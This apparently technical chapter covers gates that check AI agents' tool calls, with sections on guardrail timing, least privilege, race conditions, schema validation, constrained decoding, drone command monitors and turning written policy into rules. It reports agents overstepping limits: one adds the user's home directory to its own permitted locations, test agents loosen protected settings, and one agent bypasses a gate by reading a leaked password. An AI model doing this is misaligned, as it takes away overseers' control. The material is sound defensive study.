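By default, an input guardrail in the SDK starts at the same moment as the agent. Suppose that the guardrail calls a model and takes 0.8 seconds, that the agent's own model needs 0.5 seconds to propose a tool call, and that the tool needs 0.1 seconds to run. The tool finishes after 0.6 seconds. The guardrail then raises its error, correctly, 0.2 seconds too late. In general, the first tool call takes full effect before the error whenever

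t(model) + t(tool) < t(guardrail).

The error cannot reverse a change that another part of the program has already made.

rach (2025), in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, reported the problem in version 0.0.7 of the SDK. The example was a guardrail against deleting files, attached to an agent with access to a file system: the guardrail could trigger and the agent could still do the damage. The proposed fix made the agent's first step wait for the guardrail. An OpenAI maintainer closed the proposal three days later, replying that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers could run their own check before starting the agent.

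When rach asked for the reason, the maintainer cited latency. The agent can make progress while the guardrail runs, which saves time if the guardrail finds nothing wrong. With the invented timings above, a permitted request takes 0.8 seconds in parallel and 1.4 seconds if the agent waits. Running the check in parallel is reasonable for a chatbot whose guardrail exists to save money on off-topic questions, as in the example in OpenAI's guides, but it is a poor choice for an agent that can delete files.

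The SDK later gained an option that does what the proposal asked for, which RVV-karma (2025) documented in November 2025. Setting `run_in_parallel=False` makes the guardrail finish before the agent starts, but parallel execution remained the default. Later releases made the late error less harmful. Version 0.8.0, from February 2026, cancels the model's task when a parallel guardrail triggers (NewReleases, *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*). Version 0.14.1, from April, stops tools from running in streamed runs once the SDK detects that a guardrail has triggered (NewReleases, *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*). In the JavaScript SDK, version 0.4.13 makes non-streamed runs wait for parallel guardrails before resolving the model's turn (NewReleases, *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13*).

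Cancelling an agent cannot undo actions it has already taken, and the Python guide warns that an agent may have executed tools before the cancellation. Developers who need the guardrail to run first have to choose blocking execution themselves. Even then, an input guardrail checks the user's message before any tool call exists, so it could stop a clearly forbidden request but could not compare a proposed pump rate with a prescription.

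### A second route to the same effect

Suppose the hospital's harness keeps the pump system's password in a settings file, and the assistant has one tool for reading files and another for sending web requests. The gate around `set_rate` still works, but the assistant can bypass it by reading the password and sending requests to the pump system itself, with all the access the password grants. This can happen without an attacker, since the agent at PocketOS came across its over-broad token while trying to fix an ordinary problem.

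Least privilege works better than a longer list of forbidden commands, because with a list the harness would need to recognise every command that could have the same effect. Only the gate should hold the pump credential, which should allow only changes to pump rates. The pump's server will then reject a request from anywhere else, however the agent worded it.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) applies this to coding agents. The agent runs inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, where it can work without close supervision. A stand-in replaces the project's shared repository, so the agent can commit and merge code without touching the original. A credential vault holds the keys to the services the agent needs, intercepts its communications with them, and inserts the real key on the way out.

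A vault stops the agent from leaking a key, but the agent can still use all of the key's permissions through the vault. A key that can delete every database is still dangerous, so keys in the vault also need narrow permissions.

In one of Toyoda and colleagues' set-ups, a firewall blocked every outgoing connection that didn't go through the proxy. It stopped both direct network actions in the test, and the kernel's record showed that neither took effect. The firewall needed no information about the agent or its tools.

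### State that changes after the check

The pump gate reads the prescription, compares the rate with the limit and then changes the pump. If a doctor lowers the prescription between the comparison and the change, the gate sets the pump to a rate that the new prescription forbids. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Agents often check a file or record in one step and act on it several steps later, by which time it may have changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a set of 66 realistic tasks to study this flaw. They tried rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools so that a check and the action that depends on it happen in one call. Together, these remedies reduced the share of executed trajectories with the flaw from 12 to 8 per cent.

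The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web-browsing agents. The page can change after the agent picks a button and before it clicks, so the same click can have a different effect.

The standard engineering reply is to make the check and the action atomic, so that nothing else can change the relevant state between them. In the pump code, a lock can do this:

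```
def gated_set_rate(patient, drug, ml_per_hour):
    with prescription_lock(patient):
        limit = prescribed_maximum(patient, drug)
        if limit is None or ml_per_hour > limit:
            raise ForbiddenAction("no prescription, or rate above its limit")
        pump.set_rate(patient, drug, ml_per_hour)
```

While the gate holds the lock, the doctor's new prescription has to wait. This works only if the prescribing software uses the same lock, which is easier to arrange when the check is inside the tool than when it is inside the agent framework. A gate for a browser agent usually cannot lock someone else's web page. Just before the click, it can compare the page with what the agent saw, but this only shortens the time in which the page can change unnoticed.

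The lock also does not respond if the prescription changes one second after the pump's rate does. The pump then runs at a rate that is no longer permitted, even though the gate worked correctly. The hospital needs a separate rule that responds to the new prescription.

Several agents working at once create a similar race over the gate's records. Suppose a rule allows three pump changes an hour, two have happened, and two agents each propose another. If both checks read "two" before either writes "three", both changes go through. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system that runs each check as a separate, short-lived process, so a lock inside one process would not affect the others. The system instead locks a file that all the processes share, and holds the lock from reading the record until the update is complete. The second check has to wait, so it reads "three" and refuses the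 change.

Human approval lengthens the time between the check and the action from milliseconds to hours. The Agents SDK lets an application save a paused run and resume it after someone approves the call. By then the prescription may have changed, so the gate has to apply its rule again just before the call runs, even though a person has approved it.

### A gate that the agent can edit

Some agents have a tool for changing their own settings, which may include the limits on what they are allowed to do. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes an agent whose user wanted a new file. The user's home directory was off limits to the agent, so it added that directory to its own list of permitted locations and then created the file.

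Tests in Dispach, the software that runs the agent, measured how often the agent changed protected settings. Six settings counted as protected, including where the agent may write, who may send it messages and which commands it may not run. Some requests named the change outright. Others only described a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, for which the quickest solution was to loosen a limit. With no defence, the model gpt-5.6-luna saved a change to a protected setting in 25 of 72 cases (35 per cent). Every change made in response to a described goal complied with the user's literal request.

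Prohibitions in the prompt worked only on requests phrased in the same terms:

| Prohibition in the prompt | Limits loosened when the request named the change | Limits loosened when it described a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Names the six settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Describes the six effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

With both texts in the prompt, 4 of 36 cases still got through. Each type of request had only six wordings, so these numbers are better evidence of a pattern than of a precise rate.

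Hossain and Mahmud then put a check inside the settings tool that refuses any change to the protected settings. Across two models and 167 cases, the agents tried to make such a change 65 times, and none were saved. The code guarantees that none would be, so the number of attempts is more useful, because it shows that the check had changes to block. Legitimate changes to other settings succeeded about as often as before.

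The check blocks a change even when the owner asks for it in conversation, because the tool cannot distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's. For most settings, it also blocks changes that would tighten a limit, because it cannot always distinguish a tighter value from a looser one. The owner can bypass these false blocks by editing the settings file by hand. The guarantee covers only changes made through this tool, so Hossain and Mahmud say a deployment relying on it must not give the agent a shell.

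The guarantee is broader when the gate's rules belong to a separate account that the agent's process cannot write to. In *ActPlane*, a privileged process loads the main policy into the kernel before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change it afterwards. The agent may add its own rules during the run. An attacker who controls the agent can weaken those added rules, but the main policy still applies to the agent and every program it launches.

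In the hospital, the assistant's account would have permission to read the prescribed limits but not to change them or the gate's code. A doctor who wants a higher limit would enter it in the prescribing system under their own login.

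## Checking the form of an output before checking permission

The pump gate compares `ml_per_hour` with the prescribed limit, which works only if `ml_per_hour` is an ordinary number. If a model sent the word "six", a negative number or no rate at all, the comparison would crash or give a meaningless result. A gate therefore needs to check the form of a tool call before it applies the policy rule.

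### Schema validation step by step

Suppose the arguments of a `set_rate` call arrive as text in JSON, a common format for structured data. Schema validation turns the text into an object that the rest of the program can rely on:

1. Parse the text, and stop if it isn't valid JSON.
2. Check that every required field is present.
3. Reject any field that the schema does not name.
4. Check the type of each value.
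5. Check that each number is within its range.
6. Build a typed object from the checked values.

In Python, the hospital's version might look like this:

```
import json
from dataclasses import dataclass

class MalformedCall(Exception): pass
class ForbiddenAction(Exception): pass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class SetRate:
    patient: str
    drug: str
    ml_per_hour: float

def parse_set_rate(text):
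    try:
        args = json.loads(text)
    except ValueError:
        raise MalformedCall("arguments are not valid JSON")
    if type(args) is not dict or set(args) != {"patient", "drug", "ml_per_hour"}:
        raise MalformedCall("need exactly patient, drug and ml_per_hour")
    if type(args["patient"]) is not str or type(args["drug"]) is not str:
        raise MalformedCall("patient and drug must be text")
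    if type(args["ml_per_hour"]) not in (int, float):
        raise MalformedCall("ml_per_hour must be a number")
    if not 0 < args["ml_per_hour"] <= 100:
        raise MalformedCall("ml_per_hour must be above 0 and at most 100")
    return SetRate(**args)
```

The upper bound of 100 is the highest rate the invented pump can deliver. It is the same for every patient at every hour, so it can go in the schema. The prescribed maximum depends on the patient and can change during the day, so it belongs in the policy rule.

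An unknown field can become dangerous even if the gate has no use for it. If the pump's software later adds an optional field called `override_limit`, a gate that ignores unknown fields and forwards the original text will forward that field without checking it.

A gate that passes on only the typed `SetRate` object, not the original text, sends the rate it checked. Suppose the text contains the rate twice, first as 60 and then as 3. Python's JSON parser keeps the last value, but some other parsers keep the first. If the gate forwards the text, it may approve 3 while the pump's parser reads 60.

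### Four calls to the pump

The complete gate validates the form, takes the lock on the prescription, applies the policy rule and only then changes the pump:

```
def gated_set_rate(text):
    call = parse_set_rate(text)
    with prescription_lock(call.patient):
        limit = prescribed_maximum(call.patient, call.drug)
        if limit is None or call.ml_per_hour > limit:
            raise ForbiddenAction("no prescription, or rate above its limit")
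        pump.set_rate(call.patient, call.drug, call.ml_per_hour)
```

Suppose patient P-207 had a prescription for up to 8 ml of morphine per hour, and at one o'clock a doctor lowered it to 4. The assistant then sends four calls that differ only in the rate:

| Rate in the call | Form | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"six"` | Fails | Not checked | `MalformedCall: ml_per_hour must be a number` |
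| `600` | Fails | Not checked | `MalformedCall: ml_per_hour must be above 0 and at most 100` |
| `6` | Passes | Fails | `ForbiddenAction: no prescription, or rate above its limit` |
| `3` | Passes | Passes | The pump changes to 3 ml per hour |

An hour earlier, when the limit was still 8, the gate would have allowed the call for 6 ml.

The policy rule would have refused 600 as well, since 600 is more than 4. The range check is still useful because it doesn't depend on the hospital's records. If somebody had typed the prescription as 4000, the policy rule would have allowed a rate of 600, and only the range check would have stopped it.

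### How bad input gets past a rule

Without validation, the comparison `ml_per_hour > 4` can fail in more than one way. For example, Python raises an error if `ml_per_hour` is the word "six". The pump gate is fail-closed, so the error stops the call. A fail-open gate, like the airline gates described earlier, would let the call through.

Other values pass the check without an error, so the gate would approve the call. A rate of −6 is not greater than 4, so the rule does not block it and the pump receives a negative rate. Python's JSON parser also accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is greater or less than something is false. In JavaScript, `"six" > 4` is also false.

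How the programmer writes the range check also matters. The code above rejects a rate unless it is above 0 and at most 100, and NaN fails that test. If the programmer had written "reject the rate if it is 0 or less, or more than 100", NaN would have passed, because both comparisons with NaN are false. The code above follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted and refuse everything else.

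### Constrained decoding

Validation rejects a malformed call after the model has written it, while constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. The decoding software first converts the schema into a grammar. Then, at each step, it picks the next token (a short piece of text) from only those the grammar allows. After `"ml_per_hour":` in a pump call, it would allow only tokens that can begin a number, so the model could not write "six".

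The main providers offer schema enforcement as a setting. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes it for the arguments of tool calls. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* distinguishes it from an older "JSON mode", which ensures valid JSON but not a match with any particular schema, so a call in JSON mode could still lack a required field such as a rate.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open models on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or calling a function. Without constraints, each model's outputs matched the schema in 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either of two constrained decoding tools, every model's outputs matched it in all 14.

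The constraint removed some errors of content as well as the errors of form. Two models had written receipt prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, and under the constraint they wrote the correct numbers. Other errors remained. On a task that required a web search followed by an email, the smallest model called only the search tool, and the output was valid because the schema accepted a list with one call. Another model made both calls under the constraint, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

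Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the same gap on tool calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard:

| Model | Valid form, unconstrained | Valid form, constrained | Correct call, unconstrained | Correct call, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

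A call counts as correct here if it has the expected function and arguments. Verma also tested requests that no tool suited. Mistral-7B still made a call for 54 per cent of them, and schema validation would accept such a call if it was well formed.

These are small models, and current ones should do better on both measures, but larger models also show a gap. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema in the prompt. GPT-5.4, one of the best, matched the schema in 99.3 per cent of cases but got only 79.8 per cent of the values exactly right. The true error rate is lower than 20 per cent because the scoring is strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the reference answer is "American". A pass rate of 99.3 per cent would still mean about seven malformed outputs in every thousand, which is a reason to validate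 them.

### The costs and gaps of constrained decoding

In Verma's tests, unconstrained generation was 1.05 to 1.27 times as fast as constrained decoding. Constraints can affect accuracy much more. Enforcing a grammar lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3, though Llama's tool calls in the table were unaffected. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that constraints helped weaker models but cut Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt accuracy from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent. A hospital would need to test constrained decoding on its own model and tools.

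The providers' guarantees also have exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three:

- If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema.
- If the output reaches its length limit, it may stop halfway through.
- If a schema lists the permitted values of a text field, the model may return one of them with different capital letters.

The last exception also applies to tool calls, and the API gives no error when it happens. If the hospital's schema lists "morphine sulfate" and the model returns "morphine Sulfate", a rule that sets a lower limit when the drug equals "morphine sulfate" would not apply. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when comparing such values. The pump gate would block the call if the wrongly capitalized name matched no prescription.

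Constrained decoding may not cover ranges either. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services do not support minimum and maximum values in these schemas. OpenAI does, except for fine-tuned models. With Anthropic's version, a model could therefore send a pump rate of 600 and still meet every constraint the decoder enforces. Large schemas are also a problem. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested a 369-field schema for company filings, and none of the outputs were valid, even with the providers' structured modes turned on.

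A constrained model has to fill in every required field. If a nurse asks for morphine without giving a rate, an unconstrained model might leave the rate out, and validation would catch the omission. A constrained model may instead invent a rate, which may be within the prescription. OpenAI warns that a model can hallucinate values when the input does not fit the schema. One solution is to let the model enter `null` when the rate is missing and have the gate refuse `null`.

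In November 2025, Anthropic told developers that strict mode meant "No need to validate and retry tool calls". On the current documentation page, Anthropic still promises that developers won't need to retry calls because of schema violations, but it now lists exceptions.

Developers should validate calls even when they use constrained decoding, because the pump's server cannot determine whether a request came from a constrained model, an unconstrained one or a nurse's own program. Constrained decoding reduces the number of invalid calls, and validation rejects those that still reach the server.

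### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that uses schemas to check permission as well as form. The gate modifies the software libraries an application uses to communicate with a model, so it can intercept tool calls without changes to the agent's code. Calls made outside those libraries bypass it.

AEGIS handles each intercepted call in three stages. It first extracts every piece of text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and treats the call as suspicious if anything is left over. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack, such as a database query with a second, destructive command attached. Finally, it applies the operator's policies, which are written as JSON Schemas. AEGIS then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

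One published policy is meant to make a database tool read-only by refusing any query that contains INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, DROP, ALTER, CREATE or TRUNCATE. JSON Schema patterns are case-sensitive but SQL commands aren't, so the policy as printed would allow `drop table users`. It would also refuse a harmless query that reads a column called LAST_UPDATE. AEGIS's pattern stage might catch some of the forbidden queries that this policy misses. A database account with read-only permission would avoid both errors.

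In the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues publish, the policy stage receives only the tool's name and its arguments. A schema used as a policy there could cap every pump at 100 ml per hour, but it could not look up the prescription for P-207.

In tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks, including 11 SQL injections, 11 prompt injections and 8 shell injections, along with attempts to reach private files or hide text deep inside the arguments. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. All six were database queries containing OR, which also appears in a common SQL injection. Across 1,000 calls on a local machine, AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the delays were under about 23 milliseconds. This is very little compared with the seconds a model often takes to respond.

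Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of everything AEGIS will face, blocking all 48 would not rule out a miss rate of about 6 per cent, or one attack in seventeen. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in 48 attempts is (1 − *m*)^48, which is still 5 per cent when *m* is about 6 per cent.

However, Yuan and colleagues derived the attacks from documented techniques rather than sampling them at random, and AEGIS's patterns target the same kinds of technique. The test shows that the patterns work on the attacks they were built for, and it would catch a later code change that broke one. It gives little information about an attacker who knows the patterns and writes an attack to avoid them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants.

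The false-block rate also depends on the agent's task. An agent that often writes queries with OR would trigger more false blocks than one that never uses a database, which might trigger none. If the rate is 1.2 per cent and calls are independent, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 70 per cent chance of at least one false block. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools, which would reduce these false blocks but could let real injections through.

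### Well-formed commands that crash a drone

Drone engineers have documented the same problem for longer. Most small drones take commands from a ground station through MAVLink, a protocol that defines more than 200 kinds of message and the fields in each. MAVLink specifies how to write a command to open the parachute, but it cannot stop the ground station from sending that command at a dangerous moment.

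In *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) address "stealthy attacks", in which every message is legal but the result is harmful. The sender might be a disgruntled employee at the ground station. Their monitor, DATUM, receives each message before the drone's autopilot does and checks it against rules about message order and values.

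One rule covers the upload of a flight plan. The ground station announces how many items it will send, and the drone then requests them one at a time. A user of the ArduPilot autopilot reported that a drone had accepted fewer items than the ground station had announced. Items from an earlier failed upload were still in memory, and midway through the flight the drone began to follow the old plan. Every message in such an exchange can be well formed. DATUM's rule, slightly simplified, is:

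```
ground → drone:  MISSION_COUNT(N)              require 1 ≤ N < item limit
repeat with curr = 0, 1, ..., N − 1:
    drone → ground:  MISSION_REQUEST_INT(x)    require x = curr
    ground → drone:  MISSION_ITEM_INT(y)       require y = x
drone → ground:  MISSION_ACK(result)           require result = error, or curr = N
```

The first line is an ordinary range check that a schema could contain. The other lines require memory, because the monitor has to count the items that have arrived. If N is 5 and only four items have arrived, `curr` is 4, so the drone may report an error but not success.

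Other rules depend on the drone's state. ArduPilot's documentation says that the parachute should open only if the motors are armed, the drone isn't climbing or doing acrobatics, and it is above a minimum height. Earlier researchers found that ArduPilot did not enforce these conditions, and they got it to open the parachute during a climb. DATUM can turn each condition into a check.

A third rule covers settings that are dangerous only in combination. The PX4 autopilot has a maximum pitch rate setting, which limits how fast the drone may tilt, and it accepts values up to 1,800 degrees per second. The default is 220, but a value of 221 can cause a crash if two related settings are high. Checking each setting against its own range would not catch this combination.

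The published formulas also show how easily a rule can go wrong. The parachute formula requires the drone to be at or below the minimum height, although the text beside it correctly says above. The pitch formula is

n < (p × MC_PITCH_P) × (q × MC_PITCHRATE_FF),

where n is the new maximum, the two names are the related settings, and p and q are weights. With positive weights, the formula allows a higher maximum as the two settings rise, which is the opposite of what the drone needs. The default value of the second setting is 0, and in that case the formula refuses every new maximum.

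Tests that contain only attacks might not reveal these mistakes, because an overly strict rule can still block every attack. Tests also have to include legitimate commands, as the AEGIS test did.

### Platum

DATUM's rules are hard to write because an engineer must add parts of a mathematical proof to each one. Its checker also needs more memory than many flight controllers have available. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called Platum. For each message, the engineer supplies the sender, the receiver, the message name, a name for its contents and the condition those contents must meet.

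Platum checks that the rules make sense together before it generates code. No two options at the same point may have the same name, no loop may run without a message, and every state except the end must lead to another state that exists. These checks can find a rule that would leave the monitor stuck, but not a rule whose parachute height condition is reversed.

Platum then generates a short C program that keeps track of the current state. When a flight plan is announced, the program checks that the message is of the expected kind, decodes its fields, and tests whether the count is at least 1 and below the limit. It moves to the next state only after these checks pass. The pump gate also checks the form of an output before applying the rule.

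Platum delayed each message by a total of 13.33 microseconds in the test set-up, compared with 56.74 for DATUM. Amorim and colleagues call this a fourfold reduction, but some of the gain may come from the hardware, because they ran Platum on a newer Apple machine and took the DATUM figure from the earlier paper, which used an Intel one. Both delays are tiny compared with the 2 to 5 milliseconds a message usually takes to reach a drone.

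So far, Platum covers only the upload of flight plans. The researchers have not yet proved that the generated C program accepts exactly the exchanges that the rules allow.

### Making sure the monitor sees every message

A drone runs a lot of software besides DATUM and the autopilot, including network drivers with known security flaws. An attacker who takes over a driver could bypass DATUM's rules by sending commands straight to the autopilot.

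In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, researchers used seL4 to isolate a drone's software components from each other. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core, with a formal proof that components cannot interfere with each other except through channels the designer has set up. The programme's autopilot software also checked that each command was authentic and well formed. But Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* that the autopilot would still have obeyed a harmful command that passed both checks.

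They therefore combined the two approaches. seL4 isolates the network software from DATUM and the autopilot. The network software can write incoming messages to one shared area of memory, but cannot reach the autopilot's memory or control its programs. DATUM checks messages from the shared area before they reach the autopilot. An attacker who controls the network software can still send bad messages, but cannot bypass DATUM.

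The isolation ensures that nobody can tamper with the check and that the system always invokes it, which are two of the conditions Anderson set in 1972. It does not make DATUM's rules correct. The proof covers the kernel but not the Linux systems and message-passing programs that run on top of it.

The researchers tested the design in simulation with two autopilots, measuring the average delay per message:

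| Autopilot | Ordinary Linux | With seL4 isolation | With isolation and DATUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | 3.42 ms | 3.81 ms | 4.06 ms |
| PX4 | 1.01 ms | 6.69 ms | 6.94 ms |

DATUM added only about a quarter of a millisecond in each case. Isolation added far more for PX4, and Amorim and colleagues attribute most of that delay to how their two virtual machines exchange data, which they expect to improve. Isolation and DATUM together used about 46 megabytes of extra memory.

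In a separate test, DATUM detected all three attacks that its rules were written for, which targeted the flight plan, the parachute and the pitch settings. The researchers sent the attack messages directly to the checker, so this test did not include a takeover of the network software. The claim that an attacker who takes over that software cannot bypass the check depends on seL4's proof and the system's configuration.

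Stricter rules can also cause false blocks in flight. A skilled pilot might open the parachute outside the documented conditions to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash, but DATUM would block the command. Amorim and colleagues accept this because unskilled pilots make dangerous mistakes, and they let operators adjust the rules to a pilot's experience.

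## Writing the rule that the gate applies

Someone has to turn a policy written for people into conditions that code can test. If those conditions are wrong, the gate still applies them reliably. In the airline experiment, for example, most of the baggage gate's blocks were false. Company policies can be long, so researchers have started using language models to translate them. The gate then repeats any mistake in the model's rule on every call.

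### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

Some gates for agents now list what is permitted, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available in March 2026 according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), checks calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS says the gateway blocks everything until a policy permits it. An example rule from AWS lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500. The gateway would refuse a $600 refund because no rule permits it.

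These rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language that also has forbid rules. According to Cedar's documentation, a matching forbid rule overrides any number of matching permit rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that checks forbid rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. Giving forbid rules priority helps when several people write rules. If the hospital forbids remote pump changes during surgery, a ward that later permits morphine changes can't accidentally cancel the ban.

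Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a rule language with the opposite default, in which an action goes ahead unless a rule stops it. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. This one is for a household robot:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition uses a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, so the robot may water a plant but may not pour water on a laptop or any other unlisted object. This rule is a permitted list for pouring, but the robot's other actions need their own rules.

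### When a fact is missing

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system for turning written policies into gate rules, which it divides into prohibitions and preconditions. A prohibition blocks an action while some condition is true, and a precondition blocks an action until some condition is true. The two can express the same policy, but they behave differently when the gate lacks the information needed to check the condition.

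Suppose the hospital doesn't want morphine given to patients who are allergic to it. A programmer could write either of these checks:

```
# Prohibition
if record.get("morphine_allergy") == "yes":
    raise ForbiddenAction("allergy on record")

# Precondition
if record.get("morphine_allergy") != "no":
    raise ForbiddenAction("no allergy check on record")
```

| Allergy field in the record | Prohibition | Precondition |
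|---|---|---|
| "yes" | Blocks | Blocks |
| "no" | Allows | Allows |
| Empty | Allows | Blocks |

If the field is empty, the prohibition may let a forbidden output through without leaving a trace, while the precondition may block an acceptable output, which a nurse will notice. Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

An example from the blog One Cloud Please shows how easily a prohibition in Cedar can fail. One rule permits connections to all endpoints, and another forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless a field called `viaAdminNetwork` is true. When a request comes from another network, the software omits this field instead of setting it to false, so the forbid rule causes an error. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so only the permit rule applies and the connection goes ahead. If the condition had been in the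 permit rule for that endpoint, the same error would have removed the permission. Cedar can also check rules against a schema before deployment, which helps catch misspelled names and missing fields.

### Where the gate gets its facts

The gate in NOMOS takes facts only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages. Nothing the agent writes counts as a fact, so an attacker who persuades the agent to write "the user has approved this transfer" doesn't change the gate's record of what the user approved. The pump gate likewise reads its limit from the hospital's records, not from the assistant.

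Attackers can also exploit a rule that relies on tool results. Suppose a bank's policy allows payments to anyone in the customer's transaction history. An attacker could become a permitted payee by sending the customer a small payment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but their tests could not measure it because the simulated attackers could not create transactions. They suggest tightening such rules, for example by checking who paid whom or by asking the user to confirm.

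A fact can also go out of date. In NOMOS, each user confirmation covers one attempt to change something. In one airline run, the user confirmed a booking, the call failed on a formatting error, and the agent retried without asking again. The gate blocked the retry. Yu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a retry may differ from what the user approved. A customer who has just said yes may see it as a false block.

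### How NOMOS turns a policy into rules

NOMOS translates a policy in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract.** The model proposes rules for each clause. It chooses the tools each rule covers and picks a condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared. The condition determines whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. The model does this five times.
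3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks each proposed rule against the tools' schemas and two tables. One table gives the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other gives the arguments each condition reads. Code then merges duplicates and drops rules that lack a majority across the five runs.
4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

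The fixed list solved an earlier problem. When the model could write conditions freely, it sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the permitted case.

The third pass catches rules that refer to real tools but could not work. For example, the policy for an online shop requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by looking up their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past the first step. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

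Yu and colleagues counted the structural defects in the rules the model proposed for the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench:

| Defect | Airline (79 proposed) | Retail (53 proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Rule requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
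| Rule covers every tool and code cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The final sets contained 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Most of the other proposals were duplicates, as expected after five runs.

When the researchers turned the checks off in a separate test, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A stronger model did not remove the problem. Six of its 91 proposals read an argument that the tool lacked, and another rule would have blocked every call because it required authentication in an airline system with no authentication tool.

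The checks mainly examine one rule at a time, so they can miss a deadlock in which two rules each block the tool the other needs.

### A rule that works but says the opposite

A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. A telecom company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

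Yu and colleagues found this by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which the agent had no gate. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition applied to a tool for resuming a phone line, where it made sense and would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the tool for resuming a line.

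The replay flags a rule if it would have refused at least 90 per cent of the calls to a given tool in successful runs. A confirmation rule for airline bookings came close, refusing 5 of 6. Most refusals of this sort happened because an agent made a second change on a single confirmation, so a person has to decide whether the rule or the agent was at fault. The replay also cannot test rules for a tool that no successful run used. AWS's AgentCore has a similar mode for live traffic, LOG_ONLY, which records what the rules would have decided without blocking anything.

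### Violations before and after

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules with gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model, as the agent. To count violations they used separate rules that they had written by hand, since the gate's own rules would have found almost none. The counts cover only calls that change data:

| | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline violations | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
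| Retail violations | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |
| Airline task success | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail task success | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, which refused 226 attempts. Task success matters because a gate that refused every change would also prevent every violation. Success rose by 8.4 percentage points with the gate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.2 to 18.0. But an agent can also pass some tasks by changing nothing. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, classify 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse the customer's request. An agent that never changed anything might therefore pass up to 48 per cent of the tasks, about the same as the agent with the gate. The airline result is good evidence that the gate stopped violations, but it only weakly supports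 the claim that the gate let legitimate work through.

The retail result is more convincing on that point, because the agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules.

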